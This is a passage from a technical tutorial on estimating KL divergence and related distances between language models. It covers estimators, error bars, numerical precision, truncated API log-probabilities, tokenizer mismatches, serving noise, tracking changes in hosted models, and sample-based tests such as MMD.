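Any fixed weight a gives an unbiased estimate, and the best weight makes it no noisier than the plain estimator. The best weight has to be estimated, and estimating it from the same responses it is applied to would introduce bias. Splitting the responses into groups and setting each group's weight using the others avoids this. On the 63 prompts, this lowered the median variance from 1.13 to 0.97 times the plain estimator's. On the rest it made little difference, so a weight of 1 is a reasonable default.

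### The film review experiment

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on two GPT-2 models. The original, P, had been trained further on IMDb film reviews. They trained a copy, Q, to write positive reviews, using preferences from a sentiment classifier. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each prompt from Q, so the experiment measured KL(Q‖P).

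Re and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with their own tuned copy. The table gives the results for one response per prompt.

| Estimator | Amini and colleagues: estimate and spread | Re and colleagues: estimate | Re and colleagues: spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 | 2.05 |
| Control variate, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
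| Control variate, fitted weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.36 | 11.44 |
| Plain and Rao-Blackwellized mixed, fitted weight | not tested | 6.69 | 1.90 |

The spreads in the two papers seem to differ because the original paper reports the spread of the average over all 512 prompts, while the later one reports the spread for a single prompt. Averaging over 512 prompts reduces the noise by a factor of √512, or about 22.6. Dividing the later figures of 3.32 and 2.05 by this gives 0.15 and 0.09, close to the original 0.16 and 0.11. Someone who read 0.16 as the noise of one response would badly underestimate how many responses they need.

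Both papers report the same ranking. In the reproduction, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had 38% of the plain estimator's variance, so the plain estimator would need about 2.6 times as many responses for the same precision.

The control variate with a weight of 1, which did well on bell curves, did far worse than the plain average here. This is because the ratio r, the original model's probability for a response divided by the tuned model's, is usually close to 0. For a typical response from the tuned model, log r is around −6.7, so r is about 0.001, and adding the correction r − 1 just subtracts almost exactly 1 from the estimate.

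For the average of r − 1 to be zero, a few responses must have a very large r. These are mostly negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned copy almost never writes. A sample with none of them makes the estimate too low by up to 1 nat, and a sample that includes one makes it much too high. Amini and colleagues attribute the low estimate of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r. A sample with too few of these rare responses would also lower the estimate.

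This gets worse quickly as the models move apart. For responses from P, the variance of r is at least e^KL(Q‖P) − 1, because the average of r² under P equals the average of r under Q, which is at least e raised to the average of ln r under Q, and that average is KL(Q‖P). When KL(Q‖P) is 10 nats, the standard deviation of r is at least 148.

Amini and colleagues also worked out how L and r vary together, and their result gives the best weight for the control variate:

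w = [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)] / Var(r)

For Schulman's bell curves, the best weight is 0.995 when the KL is 0.005, so a weight of 1 is almost perfect. When the KL is 0.5, the best weight is 0.58. If two language models were 7 nats apart in both directions, the best weight would be at most 0.013, which amounts to not using the control variate. That's why fitting the weight didn't improve on the plain estimator in the original experiment. In the reproduction, fitting the weight did worse than the plain estimator, probably because the weight is hard to estimate when a few extreme responses determine Var(r).

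The control variate is safer when applied one token at a time, as in PyTorch's version, because the ratio for a single token is usually close to 1 even when the ratio for a whole response is not. By the chain rule, you can add up the per-token estimates. This method is useful when you have only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. If you have the full distributions, it's simpler to compute each token-level KL exactly.

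Amini and colleagues also tried the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response by its probability divided by the chance that the sample includes it. It performed exactly like the plain average because long responses almost never repeat, and without repeats the two formulas are practically the same.

### Total variation from the same log-ratios

The log-ratios also give the total variation distance between the models' distributions over whole responses. This distance is the sum of P(y) − Q(y) over all the responses that are more likely under P. Factoring out P(y) turns the sum into an average over P's responses:

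TV = average of max(0, 1 − e^(−L))

The procedure for estimating total variation distance is the same up to step 3. Then, instead of averaging L, we average a value that is 1 − e^(−L) when L is positive and 0 when L is negative. In the two-token example, this value is 0.111 for responses that start with A, 0.6 for BA and 0 for BB. The probability-weighted average is 0.13, which is the exact total variation distance.

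Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the average does too, and no single response can change it much. The standard deviation of one term is at most 0.5, so 1,000 responses to 1,000 different prompts give a standard error of at most 0.016 for any pair of models. This formula also avoids the problem with the control variate, because a response with a huge r contributes zero. The other common formula for total variation, the average of |1 − r|/2, has the same expected value, but its terms have no upper limit, so one rare response can change the estimate a lot.

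Total variation can't exceed 1, and over whole responses it gets close to 1 once the models are several nats apart. A response with a log-ratio of 6.7, as in the film review experiment, contributes 0.999, and the result would look the same if most log-ratios were around 70. Total variation therefore works best for close models or short responses, and KL is more informative in other cases.

Adding up the token-level total variation distances, averaged over P's contexts, gives only an upper bound on the distance between full sequences, whereas the same sum for KL is exact. In the example, the sum is 0.1 for the first token plus 0.1 × 0.4 for the second, or 0.14, slightly above the true distance of 0.13.

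Estimating Jensen-Shannon divergence requires responses from both models. With L defined as before, the term for each response from P is ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−L)), and the term for each response from Q is ln 2 − ln(1 + e^L). The estimate is the average of the mean term for P and the mean term for Q. No term can exceed ln 2, so this estimate is also stable.

### Model maps: one set of texts for many models

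Sampling works well for one pair of models but takes a lot of compute for a large collection. With 552 models, every model would have to score every model's responses, which is about 305,000 runs, each over one model's sample of responses.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* replaces this with 552 runs. The method uses one fixed set of N prompts and responses, which need not come from any of the models being compared. Each model scores every response, and the N log-probabilities form the model's log-likelihood vector. Then, for any two models,

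KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ × Var[ ln P(y|x) − ln Q(y|x) ]

where the variance is taken over the shared set. To compute it, subtract each vector's own average from its entries, take the squared distance between the two vectors, and divide by 2N. The formula rests on the same approximation as Schulman's half-squared log-ratio, applied to shared text instead of samples from P. Plotting the vectors in two dimensions gives a map of the models. In the 2026 paper, models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families formed their own regions, and models close to each other on the map tended to have similar benchmark scores.

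The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the texts came from. It also gives the same value in both directions.

The shortcut's error can be large. In the earlier example of a behavior that P shows in 1 response out of 10,000 and Q in 1 out of 10, KL(P‖Q) is 0.105 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.596. If the shared texts follow P's distribution, half the variance of the log-ratio is only 0.0025, because the texts hardly ever include the behavior. If they follow Q's distribution, it is 2.2. Depending on the texts, the shortcut could therefore be too low by a factor of over 40 or too high by a factor of about 4 or more.

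Published results suggest that real models often violate the assumption. The map paper gives average log-probabilities for Tülu 3 8B on a set of responses drawn from its own training data, and preference training lowered the average by 24 nats per response. Because the set of texts is fixed, the KL from their source to the model rose by the same amount. KL can't be negative, so after preference training it must be at least about 24 nats, far outside the range where the approximation holds.

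The maps are still useful for sorting a large collection of models or finding the relatives of an unknown one. For the KL between two particular models, sampling from one of them is the better method.

### Error bars and how to spend the budget

A reported KL needs a margin of error, and the most common way to compute one, treating every token as a separate observation, is wrong. Tokens in the same response share a context, and responses to the same prompt share a subject, so they are not independent. If a model has changed a lot on medical questions, hundreds of tokens from one medical answer will all reflect that change but provide little information about other prompts.

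Suppose there are 100 prompts with one 250-token answer each. The token-level KL has a standard deviation of 0.1 across all 25,000 tokens, and the per-prompt averages have a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is 0.0006 if we treat the tokens as independent, but 0.003 if we treat only the prompts as independent. The second estimate is nearly five times as large and much closer to the true standard error.

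The bootstrap handles this well if it resamples prompts:

1. Draw as many prompts as the original set has, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each prompt drawn, and recompute the estimate from scratch.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Re and colleagues used such intervals for part of their results. If the reported number is a mean per token over all tokens, the code has to recompute both the total KL and the total token count for each resample. When comparing two candidates with the same reference, it helps to score the same responses from P with both and bootstrap the difference, since much of the noise is shared and cancels out.

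Resampling prompts estimates how much the result would vary with other prompts of the same kind. When the prompts are the whole population, such as a fixed set of safety tests, the only uncertainty comes from sampling the responses, so the bootstrap should keep every prompt and resample the responses to each.

The same reasoning determines how to divide a budget between prompts and responses. With N prompts and M responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

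(variance between prompts)/N + (variance within prompts)/(N × M)

Adding responses per prompt reduces only the part on the right, while adding prompts reduces both parts. The table shows the standard error for 2,000 responses divided in three ways. It uses the within-prompt spreads from the GPT-2 reproduction (3.32 and 2.05 nats) and assumes that the true KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats.

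| Design | Plain Monte Carlo | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| 200 prompts, 10 responses each | 0.160 | 0.149 |
| 20 prompts, 100 responses each | 0.453 | 0.450 |

With only 20 prompts, the choice of estimator makes no difference because almost all of the error comes from which prompts were chosen. Someone who has plenty of prompts should therefore use as many as possible and sample few responses to each.

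A sensible start is about 500 prompts with two responses each, using the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. The second response makes it possible to separate the variance within prompts from the variance between them. Half the average squared difference between a prompt's two estimates gives the variance within prompts, and the rest of the variance is between prompts. The formula above then gives the number of additional prompts needed for the target precision. If the KL is very small, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator's advantage is largest, and 500 prompts may be enough.

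When prompts are scarce, for instance because experts wrote them by hand, adding responses is worthwhile until the variance within prompts, divided by M, is about a tenth of the variance between prompts. With the Rao-Blackwellized figures in the table above, that takes about 10 responses per prompt.

Identifying which individual prompts changed most takes many more responses per prompt. If the log-probability ratio between the models has a standard deviation of 2.05 nats across responses, 100 responses to a prompt estimate its KL with a standard error of about 0.2 nats. Re and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from the larger chat models and 4,000 from GPT-2, but they were measuring how noisy each estimator was, which takes far more data than estimating the KL itself.

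## Errors in the log-probabilities: precision, truncation, tokenizers and serving noise

Even an unbiased estimator can give a wrong answer if its log-probabilities are wrong. Rounding, a truncated list of log-probabilities from an API, a mismatched tokenizer or a busy server can each change the result by more than the true KL divergence between two close models, usually without any error message.

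### Why a KL can come out negative

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Most language models run in 16-bit formats, either FP16, which keeps about three, or BF16, which keeps two to three but covers a wider range of values.

When two distributions are close, the positive and negative terms of the KL between them nearly cancel, leaving a total much smaller than the terms themselves. Suppose P gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.505 and 0.495. The terms of KL(P‖Q) are −0.004975 and 0.005025, which add up to 0.00005 nats. FP16 stores log-probabilities of this size in steps of 1/2048, or about 0.0005. After rounding, the two log-ratios are −21 steps and +20 steps, and the computed KL is −0.00024 nats.

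If Q gave the tokens 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the true KL would be 0.0872 and FP16 would return 0.0870. The rounding error is about as large as before, but it is only 0.2% of the KL.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* measured this effect on six quantized copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using PyTorch's standard KL function. The reference values come from a 64-bit calculation on the same logits.

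| Quantized copy | True KL per token | Error when computed in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, GPTQ (adjusts the weights to limit rounding damage) | 0.00045 | −19.0% |
| 8-bit, plain rounding | 0.00178 | −4.4% |
| 4-bit, three methods | 0.10 to 0.16 | at most 0.1% |
| 3-bit, plain rounding | 0.99 | 0.0% |

On the 8-bit GPTQ copy, 30% of tokens had a negative KL. Users have reported negative values since 2019, and the usual advice has been to set them to zero. That leaves the wrong positive values in place. On the same copy, the KL was off by at least 1% for 99% of tokens, and by 100% or more for about half. Setting negative values to zero also pushes the average up, as it does with Monte Carlo estimates.

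A Monte Carlo estimate of KL can be negative because of ordinary sampling noise. A token-level KL summed over the whole vocabulary has no sampling noise, so a negative value there always means a numerical error or a bug.

Converting the logits to FP32 before applying the softmax fixes the error, and it gave the correct average for all six copies. Converting after the softmax is not enough, because the rounded probabilities have already lost the information. A corrected KL function that was given the FP16 probabilities still returned a result 16.5% too high for the GPTQ copy.

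For even smaller divergences, such as the effect of quantizing a single layer, it helps to rewrite the sum as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ [P × ln(P/Q) − P + Q]

P and Q each sum to 1, so the extra terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary. Each bracket is now zero or positive, so large terms no longer cancel each other. The study computes the brackets directly from differences between logits, in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses a series when the ratio is close to 1. This took 72 milliseconds for 512 positions on one GPU, compared with 3 milliseconds for the standard function.

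Two other PyTorch results can be mistaken for findings about the models. One of its KL functions returned infinity for at least 97% of the tokens on the 8-bit copies, because about 38% of the FP16 probabilities were too small to store and became zero. The standard function's default setting, "mean", divides by both the number of positions and the vocabulary size, which turns a KL of 0.1 nats into 0.0000007 for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The "batchmean" setting divides only by the number of positions.

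### Converting logits to a coarser format

Converting FP16 logits to FP32 loses no precision, but converting them to BF16 loses some. In the same study, the BF16 conversion changed the reported KL of the 8-bit copies by 31% to 124%, whichever formula the researchers used.

BF16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, while FP16 uses steps of about 0.016. If quantization moves a logit in that range by 0.02, rounding to BF16 either erases the change or turns it into 0.125. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step of 0.125 have a standard deviation of 0.036, so the error in the difference between two models' logits has a standard deviation of about 0.05. By the half-variance approximation from the previous section, that could add about 0.001 nats to the KL at positions where several tokens compete. This is as much as the whole KL of an 8-bit copy but only about 1% of the KL of a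 4-bit copy.

Anyone measuring KL divergence should save the logits in the format the model produced, or a more precise one, and state the format when reporting a KL below about 0.01.

### When an API returns only the top tokens

An API that returns only the top 5 to 20 log-probabilities per position hides the rest of the distribution. The hidden tokens' total probability is 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities, and no hidden token can be more likely than the least likely listed token.

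Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that, for typical vocabularies, two models that return identical top-K lists can still have a total variation distance as large as the probability outside those lists. In a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on math problems, the top 20 tokens left out an average of 17.6% of the probability. This average depends on the text, because the share left out is close to zero when the next token is nearly certain. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that the top 16 tokens kept most of the probability in its setting.

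If each model reports only its top tokens, the two lists give a lower bound on the token-level KL. To compute it, we keep the tokens that appear on both lists and merge all the others into one "other" token, whose probability under each model is one minus the total probability of the kept tokens. The result is a lower bound because merging outcomes can never increase a KL.

There is no upper bound, because Q could give a hidden token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. If P sometimes produces that token, its term can be arbitrarily large.

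The hidden tokens add to the total variation at least half the difference between the two "other" probabilities and at most half their sum.

### A token that drops off the list

Suppose P gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.07, and spreads the remaining 0.05 over rare tokens. Q is identical except that it gives C 0.07 and D 0.08. The true KL(P‖Q) is 0.0013 nats. An API that returns only the top three tokens lists A, B and C for P but A, B and D for Q, so the measurer has P's probability for C but not Q's.

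| Treatment of the missing token C | Resulting KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|
| Full distributions (true value) | 0.0013 |
| Keep only A and B, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0 |
| Merge everything except A and B into "other" | 0 |
| Give C the lowest probability on Q's list, 0.08 | 0 |
| Top-k KL with a floor | 0.69 |
| Look up Q's real probability for C and merge the rest | 0.0011 |

Nikolić and colleagues define a "top-k KL with a floor" for quantized models. It takes the k most likely tokens from each of the two models, P and Q, rescales each list's probabilities to sum to 1, and adds up P × ln(P/Q) over P's list. If a token on P's list is missing from Q's, the formula sets Q's log-probability for that token to −10 (a probability of about 0.000045), because the KL would otherwise be infinite.

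The floor is meant to flag tokens that are likely under P but very unlikely under Q, which rescaling alone could hide. Here, C has a rescaled probability of 0.091 under P, so it contributes 0.091 × (−2.40 + 10), or 0.69 nats. The result is over 500 times too high, even though the only change in Q is that the third and fourth tokens switch places.

Longer lists make the penalty smaller, because the tokens near the end of a list are less probable. A missing token with a probability of 0.001 still adds about 0.003 nats, which is more than the entire KL of the 8-bit copies above.

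Nikolić and colleagues use lists of 20, 40 and 60 tokens, and in their tests the formula identifies damaged copies well. Across 41 quantized versions of Devstral Small 2, a coding model, the rank correlation with benchmark scores was −0.87 for the top-20 version on the original model's answers and −0.86 for the full KL on Wikipedia text. The formula's value should not be reported as an estimate of the full KL.

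Nikolić and colleagues could read both models' full distributions, but they truncated them because text generation usually draws on only the top few tokens, and they considered the rest irrelevant. Truncating also saves storage. For a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, one full distribution takes about 485 KB, while the top 60 tokens with their log-probabilities take 480 bytes. For a million positions, that is roughly 500 GB compared with less than half a gigabyte.

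Someone in that position can avoid the floor by storing P's top tokens, looking up Q's probabilities for the same tokens, and merging all other tokens into one outcome. This gives 0.0011 in the example, about 81% of the true value, and never overestimates.

Another option is to spread the remaining probability evenly over the unseen tokens. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) compares this with merging them into a single token when estimating how a divergence changes during training. The two methods differ little when the listed tokens hold most of the probability.

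If both models are available only through APIs, the measurer can't look up the missing probabilities, but can report either the lower bound along with the hidden probability, or the range for total variation. The two lists must also come from the same context. If both models received the same prompt, this is always true for the first token of a response, but after that the models may have written different text.

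### Different tokenizers

Token-level KL requires both models to use the same vocabulary. Fine-tuned and quantized copies normally keep the original's tokenizer, so mismatches mostly affect models distilled into a different family. One tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unh", "app" and "iness". The second token then starts after "un" for one model and after "unh" for the other, so their distributions at that position can't be compared directly.

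Both models still assign probabilities to the same texts. Amini and colleagues define the KL over strings from a shared alphabet, which can consist of characters or bytes. This suggests a procedure:

1. Sample a response from P and decode it into text.
2. Split that text with Q's tokenizer.
3. Add up each model's log-probabilities over its own tokens, including the end of the response.
4. Average the difference between the two totals, as in the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

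The Rao-Blackwellized estimator doesn't work when P and Q have different tokenizers, because it needs matching next-token distributions. A mean per token isn't meaningful either, because it depends on which model's tokens are counted. If a 400-byte response has a log-ratio of 12 nats, and P's tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and Q's into 80, the mean is 0.12 nats per P token or 0.15 nats per Q token. The mean per byte is 0.03 nats with either tokenizer.

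A smaller error remains from scoring only one tokenization of each text. A model's probability for a text is the sum over all token sequences that spell it, so scoring one sequence underestimates that probability. An underestimate for Q raises the estimated KL and an underestimate for P lowers it, so the errors partly cancel.

Tokenizers from the same model family can also differ slightly, for instance when fine-tuning adds special tokens, so anyone comparing two models should match tokens by text as well as by ID. Chauvin and colleagues, while monitoring a hosted copy of DeepHermes 3, found that the returned tokens suddenly changed while the probabilities stayed the same. They attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Matching by text alone would have made the model look very different.

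### Templates and end-of-text tokens

Giving each model its own chat template can be deliberate, but it also happens by accident. A script may apply a template twice, or add a second beginning-of-text token for only one of the models. The KL then includes the effect of a malformed prompt.

The simplest way to check that both models receive the same input is to print the exact token IDs and compare them. Running model P through both pipelines also works, because any divergence beyond ordinary numerical noise must come from the pipelines. API users can't see the template, so they can't rule out a template mismatch.

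End-of-text tokens can cause larger errors. A base model typically ends a document with one token, while a chat model may end its turn with another. Suppose P ends its answer with its own end token 99% of the time, while Q uses a different one and gives P's token a probability of 0.0001. That position alone adds 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.0001), or about 9 nats, to KL(P‖Q). This is more than the 6.7 nats between the two GPT-2 models in the film review experiment, even though a user would see no difference in the text.

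The remedy is to sum the probabilities of all tokens that end the response and treat them as one outcome. Leaving out the end of the response would also remove the 9 nats, but it would hide real differences in length.

Plotting KL by token position helps to find both problems. KL that is high mainly at the final token suggests mismatched end tokens, and KL that is high mainly at the first few tokens may come from the template. Real differences between the models can also be concentrated at the start, so the plot locates the difference but doesn't establish its cause.

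### Identical requests, different log-probabilities

A model often returns slightly different log-probabilities when it is sent the same prompt twice, even with sampling switched off. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the order of the additions. A large service may also send the second request to different hardware.

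*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) ran four models 50 times per setting on four kinds of chip, with other questions in the same batch. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noise grew with batch size and was similar across models and chips.

Most of the large changes in probability affected tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The noise in the logits was about the same for all tokens, but the softmax turns a small change e in one logit into a change of about p × (1 − p) × e in that token's probability p. If e is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. The log-probability moves by about (1 − p) × e, so rare tokens have the noisiest log-probabilities. This has little effect on KL(P‖Q), which gives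 those tokens little weight, but it matters for any method that counts all listed tokens equally.

This noise makes the measured KL between a model and itself greater than zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* ran the same Qwen weights once over the whole text and once token by token, as a chat service does. The KL between the two runs was about 0.0000000001 nats in FP32, 0.00002 in FP16 and 0.001 in BF16. In BF16, the most likely token differed at 1.9% of positions. Switching to another implementation of attention, the part of the network that combines information from different places in the text, raised the BF16 KL to 0.039 nats and the share of positions where the most likely token differed to 8%. That KL is over 20 times the KL of either 8-bit copy, even though the weights did not change.

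Noise in the log-ratio increases its variance, and therefore the KL, at every position, so averaging over more positions only estimates the inflated value more precisely. Repeating each request and averaging each token's log-probability before computing the KL reduces the error, because ten independent repetitions cut the variance of the noise to a tenth.

Some differences are the same on every run, so repeating the measurement can't remove them. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) changed a single GPU routine for 8-bit multiplication and kept the weights, prompts, graphics card and serving software the same. When the smaller of the two models tested was restarted, each routine reproduced its own output exactly. But in the largest comparison, with the model always taking its most likely token, all 64 responses differed between the two routines.

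The routines did the same integer arithmetic and differed only in how they rescaled and rounded the result. Their outputs differed by at most one BF16 step per layer, but this was enough to change the top token where the two best candidates were nearly tied, and one changed token then led to a different response. A server can return the same output every time for a given prompt and still give a different output from another server running the same model. When possible, P and Q should run on the same hardware, software and batch settings.

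### Log Probability Tracking

Serving noise is also a problem for anyone trying to find out whether a company has changed its model, because two lists of log-probabilities will differ even if it hasn't. Chauvin and colleagues designed Log Probability Tracking to tell a real change from this noise. It compares responses from one API at two different times, or from two APIs:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times to each side, asking for one token of output and its top log-probabilities.
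2. If a token is missing from one response's list but appears in others, give it the lowest log-probability on that list.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each group of ten.
4. Take the absolute gap between the two averages for each token, and average the gaps over all tokens.
5. Run a permutation test. Shuffle the 20 responses into two new groups of ten many times, and count how often the shuffled groups give a gap at least as large as the real one.

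If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap this large, noise alone would rarely produce one. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about 1 percentage point.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models of up to 8 billion parameters, making 290 copies in total. They mixed the test prompts with real user prompts to imitate a busy server.

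The measure of each method is its AUC, the probability that the method scores a changed copy higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests of one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text-based test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

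The evidence that Log Probability Tracking detects changes better overall than the algebra questions is modest, because their uncertainty ranges overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). It is clearly cheaper, though. It also reliably detected the removal of about 1 in 1,000 weights, compared with about 1 in 16 for the algebra questions and half for the text-based test.

All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. After one step, LoRA had moved the smallest model about 3,000 times less far from its original weights than full fine-tuning had.

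The low cost made it practical to monitor 189 commercial endpoints every hour. Nobody outside the companies knew when a model had really changed, so Chauvin and colleagues used strict criteria. They flagged a change only if the average gap was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint. They flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten companies, with none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

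The test can detect that something changed but not what. Its statistic doesn't measure how far the model moved, because it counts every listed token equally, whatever its probability. A rare token whose log-probability falls from −9 to −10 changes the statistic as much as a top token whose log-probability falls from −0.1 to −1.1. In KL(P‖Q), the first change contributes about 0.0001 nats and the second about 0.9.

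Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the test could be extended to measure the size of a change, but one token after the prompt "x" is a tiny part of a model's behavior. For example, a company could make answers shorter by raising the probability of the end-of-text token, and the first token might not change. They recommend using the test as an inexpensive first check and investigating more fully when it detects a change.

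## Comparing models from their text alone

Even when one of the two models returns only text, a set of responses from each can show that the models differ and can be used to estimate some distances between them. The responses provide much less information about the models' KL divergence.

The methods below all compare sets of responses because one response from each model is not enough. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that each response is a single draw from a distribution, so two different answers to one prompt may well come from the same model.

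### Why counting responses fails

The obvious approach, called the plug-in estimate, is to count how often each response appears in each set and put the frequencies into the KL formula. It works reasonably well when there are only a few possible outcomes, all common, such as the four options of a multiple-choice question. Even then it is biased upward, because chance alone makes two sets differ. With k common outcomes and N responses from each model, two identical models get an average plug-in KL of about (k − 1)/N nats. For four options and 100 answers from each model, that is 0.03 nats.

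The method fails for whole responses because almost none of them repeat. Suppose we collect 1,000 responses from each model and all 2,000 are different. Each response from P then has a frequency of 0.001 in P's set and zero in Q's, so the plug-in KL is infinite, even if P and Q are the same model.

The usual remedy for zeros is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Adding 1 to the count of each of the 2,000 responses in both sets gives a KL of 0.23 nats, and adding 0.01 gives 4.5 nats. Until responses start to repeat, the result depends only on the constant, so any two models would give these numbers and collecting more responses doesn't help.

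### The ln N limit

A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved a limit on methods that use N samples from Q to compute a lower bound on KL(P‖Q), even if the method knows P completely. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible pair of distributions, then it is at most ln N for at least 96% of the sets of N samples from Q, however far apart P and Q are.

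The proof compares Q with a model that is almost impossible to tell apart from it. Let Q′ be a model that answers like Q, except that with probability 1/N it returns a response from P instead. Two facts about Q′ matter:

- KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N, because Q′ gives every response at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it.
- N samples from Q′ include none of the responses from P with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. When that happens, they look exactly like samples from Q.

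If a method reported a bound above ln N for more than 4% of the sets of samples from Q, it would also do so for more than 1% of the sets from Q′, where such a bound is false. This would violate the requirement that the method be wrong at most 1% of the time.

With 10,000 samples, no one can certify a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, this way. Two models that differ by 0.05 nats per token are 25 nats apart over a 500-token response, and certifying that would take about 72 billion samples. The limit matters less for short responses, because at the same rate the models are only 1.5 nats apart after 30 tokens.

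The theorem limits what the samples alone can guarantee. An estimate above ln N can still be correct, but the samples can't confirm it. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on synthetic data with 128 samples per training step and a true divergence of 106 nats. One popular estimator returned 4.85, which is ln 128, and five others returned between 10 and 62. A method that fitted probability models to the data and then scored the samples with them returned 104.

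The proof depends on the 1/N share staying hidden, so it doesn't apply if both models can score text. The measurer can then look up the probability that Q gives to each of P's responses, which would reveal any such share. Averaging the log-ratios over P's responses estimates the KL, however large it is. For example, if the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, 1,000 responses estimate a KL of 25 nats with a standard error of 0.3. A strict guarantee still requires a cap on the size of any one log-ratio, since a rare response with an enormous log-ratio could otherwise change the average.

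Often the measurer has the weights of P but only text from Q. The theorem then limits KL(P‖Q) but not KL(Q‖P), because the samples now come from the first model in the formula. An identity in the appendix to McAllester and Stratos's paper suggests a way to use this. For any third model R,

KL(Q‖P) = E_{y ~ Q} [ ln(R(y)/P(y)) ] + KL(Q‖R)

The last term is never negative, so the average of log(R/P) over text from Q is a lower bound on KL(Q‖P). R could be a copy of P fine-tuned on some of Q's responses, as long as the average uses other responses from Q. The better R imitates Q, the closer the bound gets to the true value.

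### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most text-only tests avoid KL and use a distance that is easier to estimate from samples. The most common is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, which is a function that takes two responses and returns a number for how similar they are. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Average the similarity over all pairs of responses from P.
2. Do the same for all pairs from Q.
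3. Average the similarity over all pairs with one response from each model.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

If the models are the same, responses are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero on average. A positive result suggests that responses from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. Some papers call the square root of this quantity the MMD.

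The Hamming kernel, which Gao and colleagues chose for their test, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose P writes aab, aab and abb, and Q writes bab, bbb and bab. The three pairs from P match at 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The pairs from Q also average 2.33. The nine mixed pairs match at 14 positions in total, an average of 1.56. The estimate is therefore 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.56 ≈ 1.56, which matches the mixed average only by coincidence. Dividing the kernel by the response length, 3, gives each response a similarity of 1 with itself and makes the estimate 0.52.

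A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain a difference this large:

1. Pool the six responses.
2. Split the pool into two groups of three in every possible way. There are 20 ways.
3. Compute the MMD estimate for each split.
4. Find the share of splits with an estimate at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Here the real split gives 1.56, and so does the same split with the two groups swapped. Of the other splits, eight give 0.44 and ten give −0.67. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

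With three responses from each model, there are only 20 possible splits, and the p-value can't fall below 0.1 because the split with the two groups swapped always ties with the real one. A test at the usual 5% level therefore couldn't detect a difference even if the models had no responses in common. Four responses from each model allow 70 splits and a minimum p-value of 0.029. Larger sets have too many splits to list, so testers use random ones, often 500 or 1,000. If there are several prompts, the kernel counts only pairs of responses to the same prompt, and responses should be shuffled only within each prompt.

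Someone who can sample freely from P can also draw two fresh sets of samples from P many times and record how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues did this in their main experiments because a permutation test can have less power, meaning a lower probability of detecting a real difference.

### What a kernel cannot detect

The Hamming MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. It equals the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two models' frequencies. In the example, the whole difference comes from the first position, where P always writes a and Q always writes b.

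Two models can have the same token frequencies at every position and still write completely different texts. Suppose P writes ab half the time and ba half the time, while Q writes aa half the time and bb half the time. The two models never write the same response, but each writes a at each position half the time. The Hamming MMD between them is therefore exactly zero, and it can't be used to tell them apart with any number of samples.

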